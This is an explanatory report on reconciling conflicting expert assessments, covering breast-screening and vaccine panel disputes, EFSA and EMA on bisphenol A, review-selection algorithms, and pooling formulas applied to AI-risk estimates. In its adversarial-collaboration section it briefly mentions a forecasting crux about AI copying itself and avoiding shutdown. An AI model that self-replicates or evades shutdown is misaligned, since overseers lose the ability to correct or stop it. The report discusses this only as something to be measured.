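The Task Force is a panel of outside experts that advises Americans on preventive care. In 2009 it recommended a mammogram every two years for women aged 50 to 74, and advised women in their forties to decide for themselves whether to start earlier. The advice was unpopular, and in the 2010 health care law Congress required insurers to base their coverage on the Task Force's older advice, which started at 40. The Task Force kept its position in 2016 but moved the starting age to 40 in 2024.

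| Body | When to start | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force, 2009 and 2016 | 50, or earlier by individual choice | Every two years, to 74 |
| Task Force, 2024 | 40 | Every two years, to 74 |
| American Cancer Society, 2015 guideline | 45, with the option of starting at 40 | Every year to 54, then every two years or yearly, while a woman is in good health and likely to live ten more years |
| American College of Radiology | 40 | Every year, with no fixed upper age |

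New trials can't explain the change in 2024, because there were none that compared screening with no screening. The trials that established the benefit began enrolling women more than 30 to 40 years ago. In those trials, screening cut deaths from breast cancer by about 12% among women aged 39 to 49 and 14% among women in their fifties. The two percentages are close, but younger women get breast cancer less often, so the same percentage prevents fewer deaths. The Task Force lowered the starting age partly because breast cancer had become more common among women in their forties, and partly because of new estimates from six teams of modellers:

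| Per 1,000 women, over a lifetime of screening | Every two years from 50 to 74 | Every two years from 40 to 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,208 | 16,116 |
| Deaths from breast cancer averted | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Years of life gained | 120.8 | 165.2 |
| False alarms | 873 | 1,376 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 12 | 14 |

An overdiagnosed cancer is one that would never have harmed the woman or been noticed. Any surgery or radiation she has for it is unnecessary, but nobody can tell that afterwards. Estimates of overdiagnosed cases for screening from age 40 varied widely across the models, from 4 to 37. A false alarm is usually less serious. It often means another scan and some anxious days, but it can also lead to a biopsy. The figures in the table are medians across the models, which is why the typical gain in deaths averted is 1.3 and not the 1.5 found by subtracting one median from the other.

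These estimates make it possible to see how values affect the advice. Screening from 50 to 74 causes about 130 false alarms for each death it averts (873 ÷ 6.7). Adding the years from 40 to 49 causes about 390 more false alarms for each *additional* death averted (503 ÷ 1.3). A panel that would accept 200 false alarms to prevent one death should therefore recommend starting at 50, and a panel that would accept 500 should recommend starting at 40. Neither would have misread the evidence. (This leaves out overdiagnosis, which would make both kinds of screening look somewhat worse.)

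The comparison also depends on how a panel measures benefit. The extra decade of screening looks three times worse than the later years when benefit is measured in deaths averted, but only about one and a half times worse when it is measured in years of life gained, with 11 false alarms per year gained compared with 7. The gap narrows because a woman who avoids dying of breast cancer in her forties has more years ahead of her than one who avoids it at 70. Patients care about both outcomes, but a panel that counts years of life has a stronger reason to recommend starting early than one that counts deaths.

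The bodies also disagree about how often women should have mammograms. According to the Task Force, annual screening from 40 to 74 would cause roughly 2,060 false alarms and 21 overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women, about 50% more than screening every two years. It found no randomised trial that compared deaths under the two intervals.

The best evidence for annual screening in younger women comes from an observational study of 15,440 cancer patients. Premenopausal patients screened every two years were 28% more likely than those screened annually to have cancer at stage IIB or later. The American Cancer Society relied on this study when it recommended annual mammograms from 45 to 54. The Task Force gave the result less weight because the researchers had not corrected for comparing many subgroups or formally tested whether menopause made a difference. Panels assessing glyphosate also gave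 different weight to the same animal studies.

The American College of Radiology prioritizes preventing as many deaths as possible and considers most false alarms a minor harm. Its members also interpret mammograms for a living, so patients may wonder about a conflict of interest, although its values alone would explain its advice.

Doctors can cope with this disagreement fairly well. All three bodies recommend a mammogram at least every two years for women between 50 and 74. A doctor can explain to a 42-year-old what she would gain and risk by starting now, without having to decide which panel is competent.

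### The dispute over childhood vaccines

For over 60 years, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a group of outside experts, recommended which vaccines Americans should get. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then decided whether to adopt its advice, and many federal and state laws refer to the resulting schedule. *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that ACIP's reviewers usually worked on each new vaccine monthly for one to two years before regulators licensed it. The committee had also used GRADE, a method for rating the quality of evidence, since 2010.

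On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory panel and began appointing replacements. Traditionally, medical and scientific organisations had nominated candidates and officials had vetted them. Kennedy said the government was putting "the restoration of public trust" ahead of any agenda for or against vaccines, as Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul* reports.

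The new committee stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines for everyone in September and hepatitis B vaccines for all newborns in December. It moved both to "shared clinical decision-making", where patients or parents decide after talking to a doctor. On 5 January 2026, the CDC changed the whole childhood schedule without consulting ACIP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026).

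Kates and Bell (2026) calculate in *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* that the changes up to January cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Some other counts start from 18, and the difference appears to be respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), because the CDC kept its advice on protecting babies from RSV but moved it to the category for high-risk groups.

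The government argued mainly that other rich countries recommend fewer vaccines. *DELIVERING GOLD STANDARD CHILDHOOD VACCINE RECOMMENDATIONS FOR AMERICANS* (2026), President Trump's executive order from August, cites an official assessment that found the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any comparable country. The order also says that most of those countries keep vaccination rates high through trust and education instead of mandates.

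Such comparisons are a good reason to review a vaccine schedule but no substitute for the review. Countries differ on several factors in an evidence-to-decision table, including how common a disease is, what a vaccine costs and how easily doctors can find the people at risk. Denmark, for example, doesn't vaccinate every baby against hepatitis B, but it tests nearly all pregnant women for the virus, so doctors know which babies need protection. A country that misses more infected mothers has a stronger case for vaccinating every newborn, even if its experts read the same trials.

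### A rival schedule and a court order

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main association of American children's doctors, published its own vaccine schedule on 26 January 2026. It was the academy's first break with the CDC in 30 years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule*. The academy kept recommending the vaccines the CDC had dropped from its routine list, and twelve other national health organisations endorsed its schedule, AJMC reports.

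By 20 January, 27 states and Washington, DC had already announced that they would not follow the CDC's advice on at least some childhood vaccines, and most of them chose the academy's advice instead. States had also formed two alliances to develop shared recommendations: the West Coast Health Alliance (California, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington) and the Northeast Public Health Collaborative (ten states and New York City).

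The states divided largely by party. In January, Kates and Bell found that every state with a Democratic governor had departed from federal advice except Virginia, whose governor had only just taken office. Virginia followed in February. Only four states with Republican governors had departed from federal advice, and two of them, Alaska and Mississippi, differed only on hepatitis B. Medical evidence doesn't vary by party, so most states were probably deciding which institution to trust rather than reviewing each vaccine themselves.

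The academy and other medical groups also sued. On 16 March, Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken the balance rule in the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the same law that the Department of Energy broke when it formed its climate group. Murphy found that only about six of the 15 members then on the committee had meaningful experience with vaccines, according to History of Vaccines. He suspended 13 appointments, the new committee's votes and the January schedule.

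The order mostly restored the schedule of January 2025, although the May 2025 change to COVID-19 advice stayed in force. It also suspended the new committee's vote to recommend clesrovimab, an antibody that protects babies against RSV. Few doctors would have objected to that vote. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether any federal recommendation for clesrovimab remains, and that this could affect insurance coverage. Cancelling a committee's work because of how an official chose its members can remove sound advice as well as bad.

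The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments, and acknowledged in its *DEFENDANTS MOTION TO EXPEDITE APPEAL* (2026) that the older schedule would continue whatever the outcome. But the committee no longer had enough members to vote and had not met by the appeal hearing on 6 October, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). The government's lawyer blamed Judge Murphy, saying that he might block any new members too. CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum* blames the government, which could have appointed qualified people through the usual vetting. At the hearing, the appeals court's chief judge said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees.

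In the August order, Trump declared a federal list of vaccines for all children that again covers 11 diseases. The order also calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots once they are available. Patient Care Online's *New Childhood Vaccine Executive Order Draws Criticism From AAP, AMA, NFID* (2026) reports that the academy and two other medical organisations objected. Parents could now find one list from the president, a longer one that a court had kept in force, and a third from their paediatrician's professional association.

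### What insurers, doctors and parents did

Insurers mostly kept paying for vaccines. AHIP, a trade association whose members insure more than 200 million Americans, had promised to cover every vaccine that ACIP recommended as of 1 September 2025, at no cost to patients, through 2026. It later extended this commitment through 2027, according to Recamara's *US insurers back vaccines through 2027 as Trump signs EO*. The law also limited the effect of the January changes. KFF's *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations* explains that insurers must generally also cover vaccines in the shared decision-making category for free.

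The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Blue Cross and Blue Shield Companies Statement on Vaccines* (2026) commits the association's companies to covering "all ACIP-recommended" vaccines through 2027, but does not specify a date for the list. If a new committee shortened the list, the companies could argue that they had promised to cover only the vaccines still on it.

It is harder to tell what doctors and parents did. An endorsement from a medical association is only indirect evidence of what individual doctors told families. Kates and Bell's warning that conflicting advice could reduce vaccination was a prediction, and vaccination rates were already falling when the schedules split. The January schedule was in force for only ten weeks. Researchers could compare states that followed it with states that didn't, but parents in those states already differed in their politics and their views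 on vaccines, so the schedule might not be the cause of any difference in vaccination rates.

### What carries over to AI risk

AI panels could adopt GRADE's separation of certainty from advice without much difficulty. The Safety Report and the UN panel could fill in the rows about evidence without giving policy advice, and each government could publish its own judgements about values and costs. If two governments disagreed about whether to restrict open-weight models, for example, their citizens could see whether the disagreement was about how dangerous the models are or how much cheap access to AI is worth.

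The certainty ratings would be less informative for AI risk. Even if researchers assign participants at random in uplift studies on biological weapons, a panel would probably lower the rating one level for indirectness, because the studies use stand-in tasks, and might lower it another for inconsistency, because the results are mixed. With both reductions, the rating would be low. Much of the other evidence on AI risk would also be rated low or very low, so the ratings would do little to help a government tell stronger claims from weaker ones.

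AI evidence also goes out of date much faster than medical evidence. The Task Force can still use mammography trials that began in the 1980s or earlier, because breasts and tumours have not changed much. A test of a 2025 model is only indirect evidence about the models of late 2026.

GRADE allows strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence in special circumstances, such as when a patient may die without treatment. Someone worried about an AI catastrophe could argue that this exception applies to AI. However severe the danger, they would still need some evidence that a particular precaution reduces it, because the exception requires some evidence that the treatment helps. A panel would have to examine each precaution separately, including the harm it might do.

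The larger obstacle for AI is the lack of an agreed outcome to measure. Breast cancer panels can argue about whether 390 false alarms are too many for one death averted because they have estimates of both. When AI models are tested before release, a false alarm would lead a developer to delay or withhold a harmless model. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many false alarms there would be for each serious incident prevented, and experts don't agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Two governments with different testing rules may therefore be unable to tell whether they disagree about facts or values.

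The vaccine dispute is a warning about appointments to scientific bodies, and a similar dispute over AI could be harder to repair. The academy could publish a credible rival schedule within weeks because it had long written one and much of the evidence was public. States had the legal power to follow it, and insurers could keep paying for the vaccines. If a government filled its AI testing institute with unqualified people, outside scientists could write a rival report just as quickly, but they could not repeat the institute's tests on unreleased models.

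## How can two conflicting assessments be compared step by step?

Someone comparing two conflicting assessments needs to find where they disagree before deciding which to believe. Doctors have a decision tree for choosing between conflicting reviews. European food law requires agencies that disagree to explain themselves in public, and some psychologists ask opponents to look together for evidence that would change their minds. Each method has weaknesses when used alone, but the three complement each other fairly well.

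### A decision tree from medicine

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and summarises them, often by combining their results statistically. Reviews of the same question often conflict. By 2014, for example, researchers had published 24 reviews on vitamin D and broken bones, and many disagreed. In 1997 Jadad, Cook and Browman published an algorithm to help doctors and policymakers choose among conflicting reviews of randomised trials.

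| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the reviews ask the same question? | Go to step 2 | Choose the one closest to the problem at hand |
| 2 | Do they include the same trials? | Go to step 3 | Go to step 4 |
| 3 | Are they of the same quality? | Compare how they extracted and combined the data, and how similar the trials were | Choose the better review |
| 4 | Did they use the same rules for selecting trials? | Compare how they searched for trials and applied the rules | Compare their use of unpublished trials, the quality of the trials, any language limits, and whether they analysed data on individual patients |

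Following the steps in order saves work, because reviews that addressed different questions don't really conflict and the reader can stop at the first step. The second question separates disputes about which evidence to admit from disputes about how to interpret it. In the glyphosate case, a reader would have gone from step 2 to step 4, because the EU assessors had company studies that IARC's rules mostly excluded.

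Lunny, Thirugnanasampanthar and colleagues (2022), in *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?*, tested whether different people get the same answer from the algorithm. They found 21 papers whose authors had used it, mostly on bones and joints. One team member removed the authors' results, and others then applied the algorithm. They made the same choice as the authors in eight cases and a different one in 13, though in four of those 13 they chose the authors' review plus one more.

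The main problem was vague instructions. Step 4 includes comparing "publication status". Lunny and colleagues took this to mean whether a review had included unpublished trials, but five groups of authors thought it meant how recent the review was. Twelve groups did not follow the steps in order.

The choice of review usually made little difference to the conclusion. In 18 of the 21 cases, the two choices agreed on the direction of the result. In the other three, one review found a statistically significant benefit and the other found no significant effect. One case concerned fluoride for the white spots that braces can leave on teeth. The authors' preferred review found that fluoride cut the risk to 39% of what it would otherwise be, with a plausible range of 26% to 59%. The review that Lunny and colleagues added put it at 46%, with a range of 18% to 115%. The two estimates are close, but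 the second is less certain.

Agreement on direction is a loose test, though, because the estimates can still differ widely in size. Two reviews of an injection for arthritic knees counted as agreeing because both favoured it, but one put the average improvement at about 17 points on a pain score and the other at less than 3. (They may have used different versions of the score.) A difference of that size would matter a great deal to a government comparing estimates of AI risk.

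In none of the 21 sets did the reviews include exactly the same trials, so nobody reached step 3, the only step that compares the quality of the reviews. Lunny and colleagues call this a design flaw. The algorithm still seems to have led people to better reviews. Lunny and colleagues rated 68% of the chosen reviews as having a low risk of bias, compared with 42% of all the reviews.

Asking about quality earlier would help only if people could agree on it. *What tool do undergraduate pharmacy students prefer when grading systematic review evidence* reports that students who rated reviews with two standard checklists agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Their agreement was 0.05 with one checklist and 0.09 with the other, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They also rated 72% of the reviews "critically low" in quality on the first checklist, but only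 12% as having a high risk of bias on the second. Professionals have similar trouble. *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence* traced a sample of face-mask studies through all the reviews that included them and found "wide and frequent discrepancies" in the scores that reviewers gave the same study.

Until someone develops a better tool, Lunny and colleagues advise choosing the review that best matches the question, has the most recent search, includes the most trials and has the lowest risk of bias. Those criteria can point to different reviews, and choosing one means discarding whatever the others got right.

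### Article 30 and the limits for bisphenol A

EU food law gives the job of explaining a disagreement to the experts who disagree. Under Article 30 of Regulation 178/2002, as it stood until the end of 2025, EFSA had to watch for potential conflicts between its opinions and those of similar bodies. If it found one, it had to contact the other body, make sure both had all the relevant information, and identify the issues likely to cause disagreement. If the other body belonged to the EU or a member state, the two then had to resolve the conflict or write a joint document on the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data. They also had to publish the document, according to the text in *Section 3 Operation* (2019). The duty to resolve or jointly explain a conflict did not cover international bodies such as IARC, so it could not have produced a joint explanation of the glyphosate dispute.

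EFSA had to write two such documents about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics and coatings that touch food. On 19 April 2023 it cut its tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can safely consume every day for life, by a factor of 20,000. On the same day, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) set a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new one, as BeverageDaily's *Bisphenol A in food is a health risk* (2023) reported. TÜV Rheinland's *EU*, a notice from a product-testing company, gives the limits per kilogram of body weight:

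| Assessment | Daily limit per kg of body weight | Daily limit for a 70 kg adult |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015 (temporary) | 4,000 nanograms | 280,000 nanograms |
| BfR, 2023 | 200 nanograms | 14,000 nanograms |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 nanograms | 14 nanograms |

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which deals with BPA because traces can get into medicines from packaging and equipment, also rejected the new limit. It had objected when EFSA published a draft for comment in December 2021, and the two agencies met in November 2022 to look for common ground. Their joint document, EFSA and EMA (2023), sets out what they still disagreed about:

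| Question | EFSA's answer | EMA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| When does a change in the body count as harm? | When the evidence as a whole links it to a disease | When direct evidence shows that it leads to the disease |
| Does the immune change seen in mice matter for people? | Yes, because the same cells play a part in human diseases such as psoriasis | Nobody has shown this, and rats did not show the change |
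| Which studies should count most? | All relevant research, weighed under a plan fixed in advance | Mainly studies run to official testing standards |
| How should an agency set a safe level? | Protect everyone over a lifetime, with extra margins for uncertainty | Start from clear harm that is relevant to people |

The immune change was an increase in Th17 cells, a type of white blood cell, in the spleens of mice whose mothers had received BPA. EMA accepted that the increase occurred, and EFSA accepted that these cells do not directly cause the most familiar kind of allergy. Both agencies were willing in principle to base a limit on a change that precedes disease, and both agreed that the main studies of sperm and egg development were not standard fertility studies. The joint document therefore narrowed the dispute from whether BPA is dangerous to how much evidence should be required to link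 an early change in mice to a disease in people.

The two agencies concluded that they could not converge because they had different purposes, methods and definitions of harm. Different purposes could justify different limits for food and for medicine packaging. But they can't explain the whole disagreement, because whether the change in mice predicts illness in people is a question of fact that doesn't depend on an agency's purpose.

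The document also lets readers judge individual arguments. EMA noted that Europeans have far more BPA in their urine than they would if they consumed it only at EFSA's new limit, and took this as a further reason to doubt that such tiny amounts matter. But urine levels would be just as high if the limit were right and almost everyone exceeded it.

BfR objected to EFSA's choice of the immune change, how it converted doses from mice to people, and how it treated uncertainty. It considered EMA's criticisms essentially the same as its own. None of the agencies had up-to-date figures on how much BPA people consume. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* adjusted EFSA's 2015 estimates and arrived at 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram a day for adults. The low end of that range is 650 times EFSA's limit but only about two-thirds of BfR's, and the high end is about twice BfR's limit. Intake may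 be lower now, since Dutch data suggest that exposure has been falling.

These figures would have helped a regulator more than further debate about the mouse studies. If some adults exceed even the looser limit, there is a case for reducing exposure whichever agency is right, and the dispute matters mostly for deciding how much to reduce it.

The argument continued after the documents were published. In April 2024 dozens of scientists wrote an article backing EFSA's limit and criticising BfR and the US Food and Drug Administration, according to AgencyIQ's *EFSA’s novel BPA assessment approach defended amid national regulatory dissent*.

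EU lawmakers have since strengthened Article 30, arguing that conflicting opinions had created uncertainty for businesses and reduced public trust. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires a joint report to give the reasons for the disagreement, including differences in method. EFSA and EMA had already done that for BPA. If EFSA and another EU body disagree about whether a substance meets the EU's hazard criteria, the regulation also lets the European Commission ask the European Chemicals Agency to propose a classification, though that would not settle a dispute about a safe daily intake.

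The law still sets no deadline. Jutta Paulus, a member of the European Parliament, proposed a six-month limit in *Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)*, but the final text left it out. EFSA and EMA took 16 months to go from the draft opinion to their joint document. If AI panels took that long, few people would still be using the models in question by the time the panels explained their disagreement.

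### Asking opponents what would change their minds

Joint documents describe a disagreement but don't commit anyone to resolving it. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work on the question together. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe the method as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

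The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried such a comparison on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. The researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts.

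| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 subject experts | 11 subject experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
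| Median chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Median year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely moved towards each other, and the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% was partly a response to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

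The study ruled out some explanations for the disagreement, since the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well and gave similar odds of very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

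Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants for "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two groups' other cruxes were mostly different, so evidence that would change one group's estimates would often not change the other's. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend), while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

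This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, suggested some of the concerned experts. The forecasts also predate almost all the AI systems now in use. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks whether fewer participants, more time and in-person meetings would work better.

Later work by the institute gives some reason to doubt the superforecasters' predictions of how fast AI will improve. In September 2025, it checked the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that later occurred. This doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction, which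 depends on much more than the speed of AI progress.

A later survey of experts by the institute shows how the wording of a question can hide disagreement. Experts had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* criticises the survey for offering no way to reject all three. An expert who expected even less progress than the slow scenario would have looked the same in the results as one who thought that scenario was about right.

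### A combined checklist

The three methods can be put in order, starting with what an official can check alone and ending with what needs the panels' help.

| Step | Question | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the panels answer the same question? | If not, use the answer closest to the decision |
| 2 | Did they use the same studies? | List every study and mark which panel used it |
| 3 | If not, why not? | Compare cut-off dates, selection rules and access to confidential results |
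| 4 | Did they read the shared studies the same way? | Compare the numbers before the conclusions |
| 5 | How much evidence does each panel require? | Ask for a joint statement, with a deadline |
| 6 | What result would change each panel's mind? | Get both panels' predictions in writing before the test |
| 7 | Does the decision depend on who is right? | If not, go ahead |

Given how differently people applied the 1997 algorithm, two officials should work through the list separately and then compare their answers.

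Suppose Panel A reports that AI gives novices substantial help in making biological weapons, and Panel B reports that there is no good evidence of this. Both panels, and all the figures below, are hypothetical.

The official first checks what each panel meant by "AI". Panel A might have assessed models without their safeguards and Panel B the versions companies offer to the public, in which case both could be right. Panel A's answer would be more useful for deciding whether a company should release a model's weights, since users can then remove the safeguards. Panel B's would be more useful for deciding whether an existing chatbot is safe enough. The official also needs to look past the headings, because the same risk can fit under more than one. In their survey of experts, Saeri and colleagues had separate categories for weapons and for dangerous capabilities, and they note that AI help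 with a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

If the panels did mean the same thing, the next step is to list the studies each one used. Say Panel A used six trials and Panel B used four, with three in common. Of Panel A's other three, one came out after Panel B's cut-off date, and two were company tests that Panel B does not accept. The first difference would disappear if Panel B updated its report. The second is a dispute about whether to trust companies' tests of their own products, and the official can ask whether anyone outside the companies has checked the results.

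The next step is to compare how the panels describe the trials they share. In one trial, 50 novices with AI and 50 with only the internet attempted a harmless stand-in task. Ten people with AI succeeded, compared with five without it. Panel A wrote that AI doubled the success rate, while Panel B wrote that the trial found no significant effect. Both statements are accurate. The difference is 10 percentage points, but because the groups were so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24, so the trial is compatible with a large benefit or none. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be roughly 3 to 17, and Panel B could no longer say there was no significant effect.

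Even if the result is clear, the panels may disagree about how much success at a stand-in task tells us about real weapons, much as EFSA and EMA disagreed about the immune change in mice. Both findings are early signs of danger. EMA could reasonably ask for direct evidence, because researchers can run further studies on whether a chemical causes disease, but nobody should run the equivalent experiment with weapons. If Panel B insists on direct evidence, its finding of "no good evidence" will not change however dangerous AI becomes, unless there is an attack. In their joint statement, the panels should therefore specify what weaker evidence Panel B would accept and what results would lead Panel A to withdraw its warning. Nothing like Article 30 appears to oblige AI panels to write a joint statement, so a government would have to ask for one.

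Finally, the panels could agree on a larger trial and write down their predictions:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI gives novices substantial help, as judged now | 70% | 20% |
| Chance that the trial will find a clear benefit | 75% | 20% |
| Judgement if the trial finds a clear benefit | 85% | 80% |
| Judgement if it does not | 25% | 5% |

Each panel's present judgement must equal the average of its two later ones, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is; otherwise, its estimates are inconsistent. For Panel A, the weighted average is 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 25% = 70%. For Panel B, it is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%.

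This trial would be well worth running. The panels are now 50 points apart, and the trial would narrow that gap to 5 points if it found a clear benefit and to 20 if it didn't. The gap would shrink because the panels expect different results but largely agree on what those results would mean. If Panel B instead said that a clear benefit would raise its estimate only to 25%, that result would widen the gap to 60 points. In that case, the panels would need to discuss what stand-in tasks can show before anyone paid for a bigger trial.

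A government may not have to wait for any of this. If requiring developers to test their safeguards is a small enough burden to be worthwhile even at Panel B's 20%, the government can require it now. A ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models would be a much greater burden, and might make sense at 70% but not at 20%, so the government has a good reason to pay for the trial before deciding on a ban.

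## Can the conclusions of several panels be combined into one estimate?

A government that has to decide before two panels settle their dispute may want to pool their probabilities, which means combining them into one figure using a stated formula. The calculation is easy, but the two most common formulas can give answers far enough apart to change the decision, and neither accounts for how much the panels have in common.

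### Two ways to average

Suppose one panel puts the chance of a major AI-assisted attack in the next five years at 2%, and another puts it at 20%. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average, which is 11%. A government that trusts one panel more can give it a larger weight, as long as the weights add up to 1.

The second formula takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). A 2% chance has odds of 1/49, and a 20% chance has odds of 1/4. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

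√(1/49 × 1/4) = 1/14

Odds of 1/14 correspond to a probability of 1/15, or about 6.7%. A government that restricts models at a threshold of 10% would therefore restrict this one under the first formula and allow it under the second.

| Panels' estimates | Linear pooling | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 20% | 11% | 6.7% |
| 0.02% and 20% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 0% and 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 2% and 90% | 46% | 30% |
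| 0.12% and 20% | 10% | 1.7% |

The last row uses the final medians of the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI catastrophe.

Linear pooling makes sense if one of the panels is right and nobody knows which. If the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, the overall chance is 11%. Linear pooling also keeps totals consistent. Suppose the first panel gives 2% for a biological attack and 20% for a cyberattack, the second gives the reverse, and only one of the two can happen. Both panels then put the chance of either attack at 22%. Linear pooling gives 11% for each, which adds up to the same 22%. The geometric mean of odds gives 6.7% for each, which adds up to only about 13%.

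The geometric mean has an advantage over linear pooling: it gives the same estimate whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose a test produces a result that is four times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Each panel should multiply its odds by four, which takes the first panel from 2% to 7.5% and the second from 20% to 50%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 22%, and so does multiplying the old pooled odds by four. Linear pooling gives 29% if the panels update first, but 33% if the government pools first and then updates. A defender of linear pooling can reply that the result is also evidence about the panels. The second panel had given such a result a higher probability, so it now deserves more weight, and with the right weights linear pooling gives 33% in either order.

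The formulas also differ in how much an extreme estimate affects the result. Under the geometric mean, a panel that lowers its figure from 2% to 0.02% cuts the pooled estimate almost tenfold, and a panel that says zero makes the result zero whatever the other panel says. With two equally weighted panels, linear pooling never gives less than half the higher estimate. This difference matters if a government may have picked one of the panels because of its members' doubts, as the US energy secretary did with the five climate authors.

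Both formulas hide how much the panels disagree. Linear pooling gives 11% when one panel estimates 2% and another 20%, and also when both estimate 11%. A government has much more reason to pay for further research in the first case.

Both formulas also leave out what evidence each panel had. Suppose both panels started with an estimate of 5%, and each then found evidence that raised its estimate to 20%. Both formulas give 20%, which is correct if the panels found the same evidence. If they found separate, independent evidence, the government should count both pieces, and the chance rises to about 54%. The right answer depends on how much the evidence overlaps, which neither formula takes into account.

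### Why five panels may count as one and a half

Panels that share data, methods or members tend to make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If n panels are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the effective number of panels is:

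n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula follows from how errors cancel in an average. Suppose five panels each estimate how many percentage points AI adds to novices' success at a laboratory task, and each is typically off by 10 points. The variance, or average squared error, is then 100. If the errors are independent, averaging the five estimates divides the variance by five, and the typical error falls to about 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 100 × (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 68, and the typical error is still 8.2 points. The five panels together are then as accurate as 100/68, or about 1.5, independent panels.

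| Number of panels | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Any number, at most | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

When panels' errors are correlated, adding more panels soon stops improving the combined estimate. Clemen and Winkler found that sources with correlated errors are worth only a limited number of independent ones, and that this limit tends to be "remarkably low". At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand panels would be worth fewer than two independent panels.

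Experts in other fields often agree this closely. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between judgements, but the formula uses the correlation between errors. Good forecasters agree partly because they follow the same facts, so their errors may be less correlated than their forecasts.

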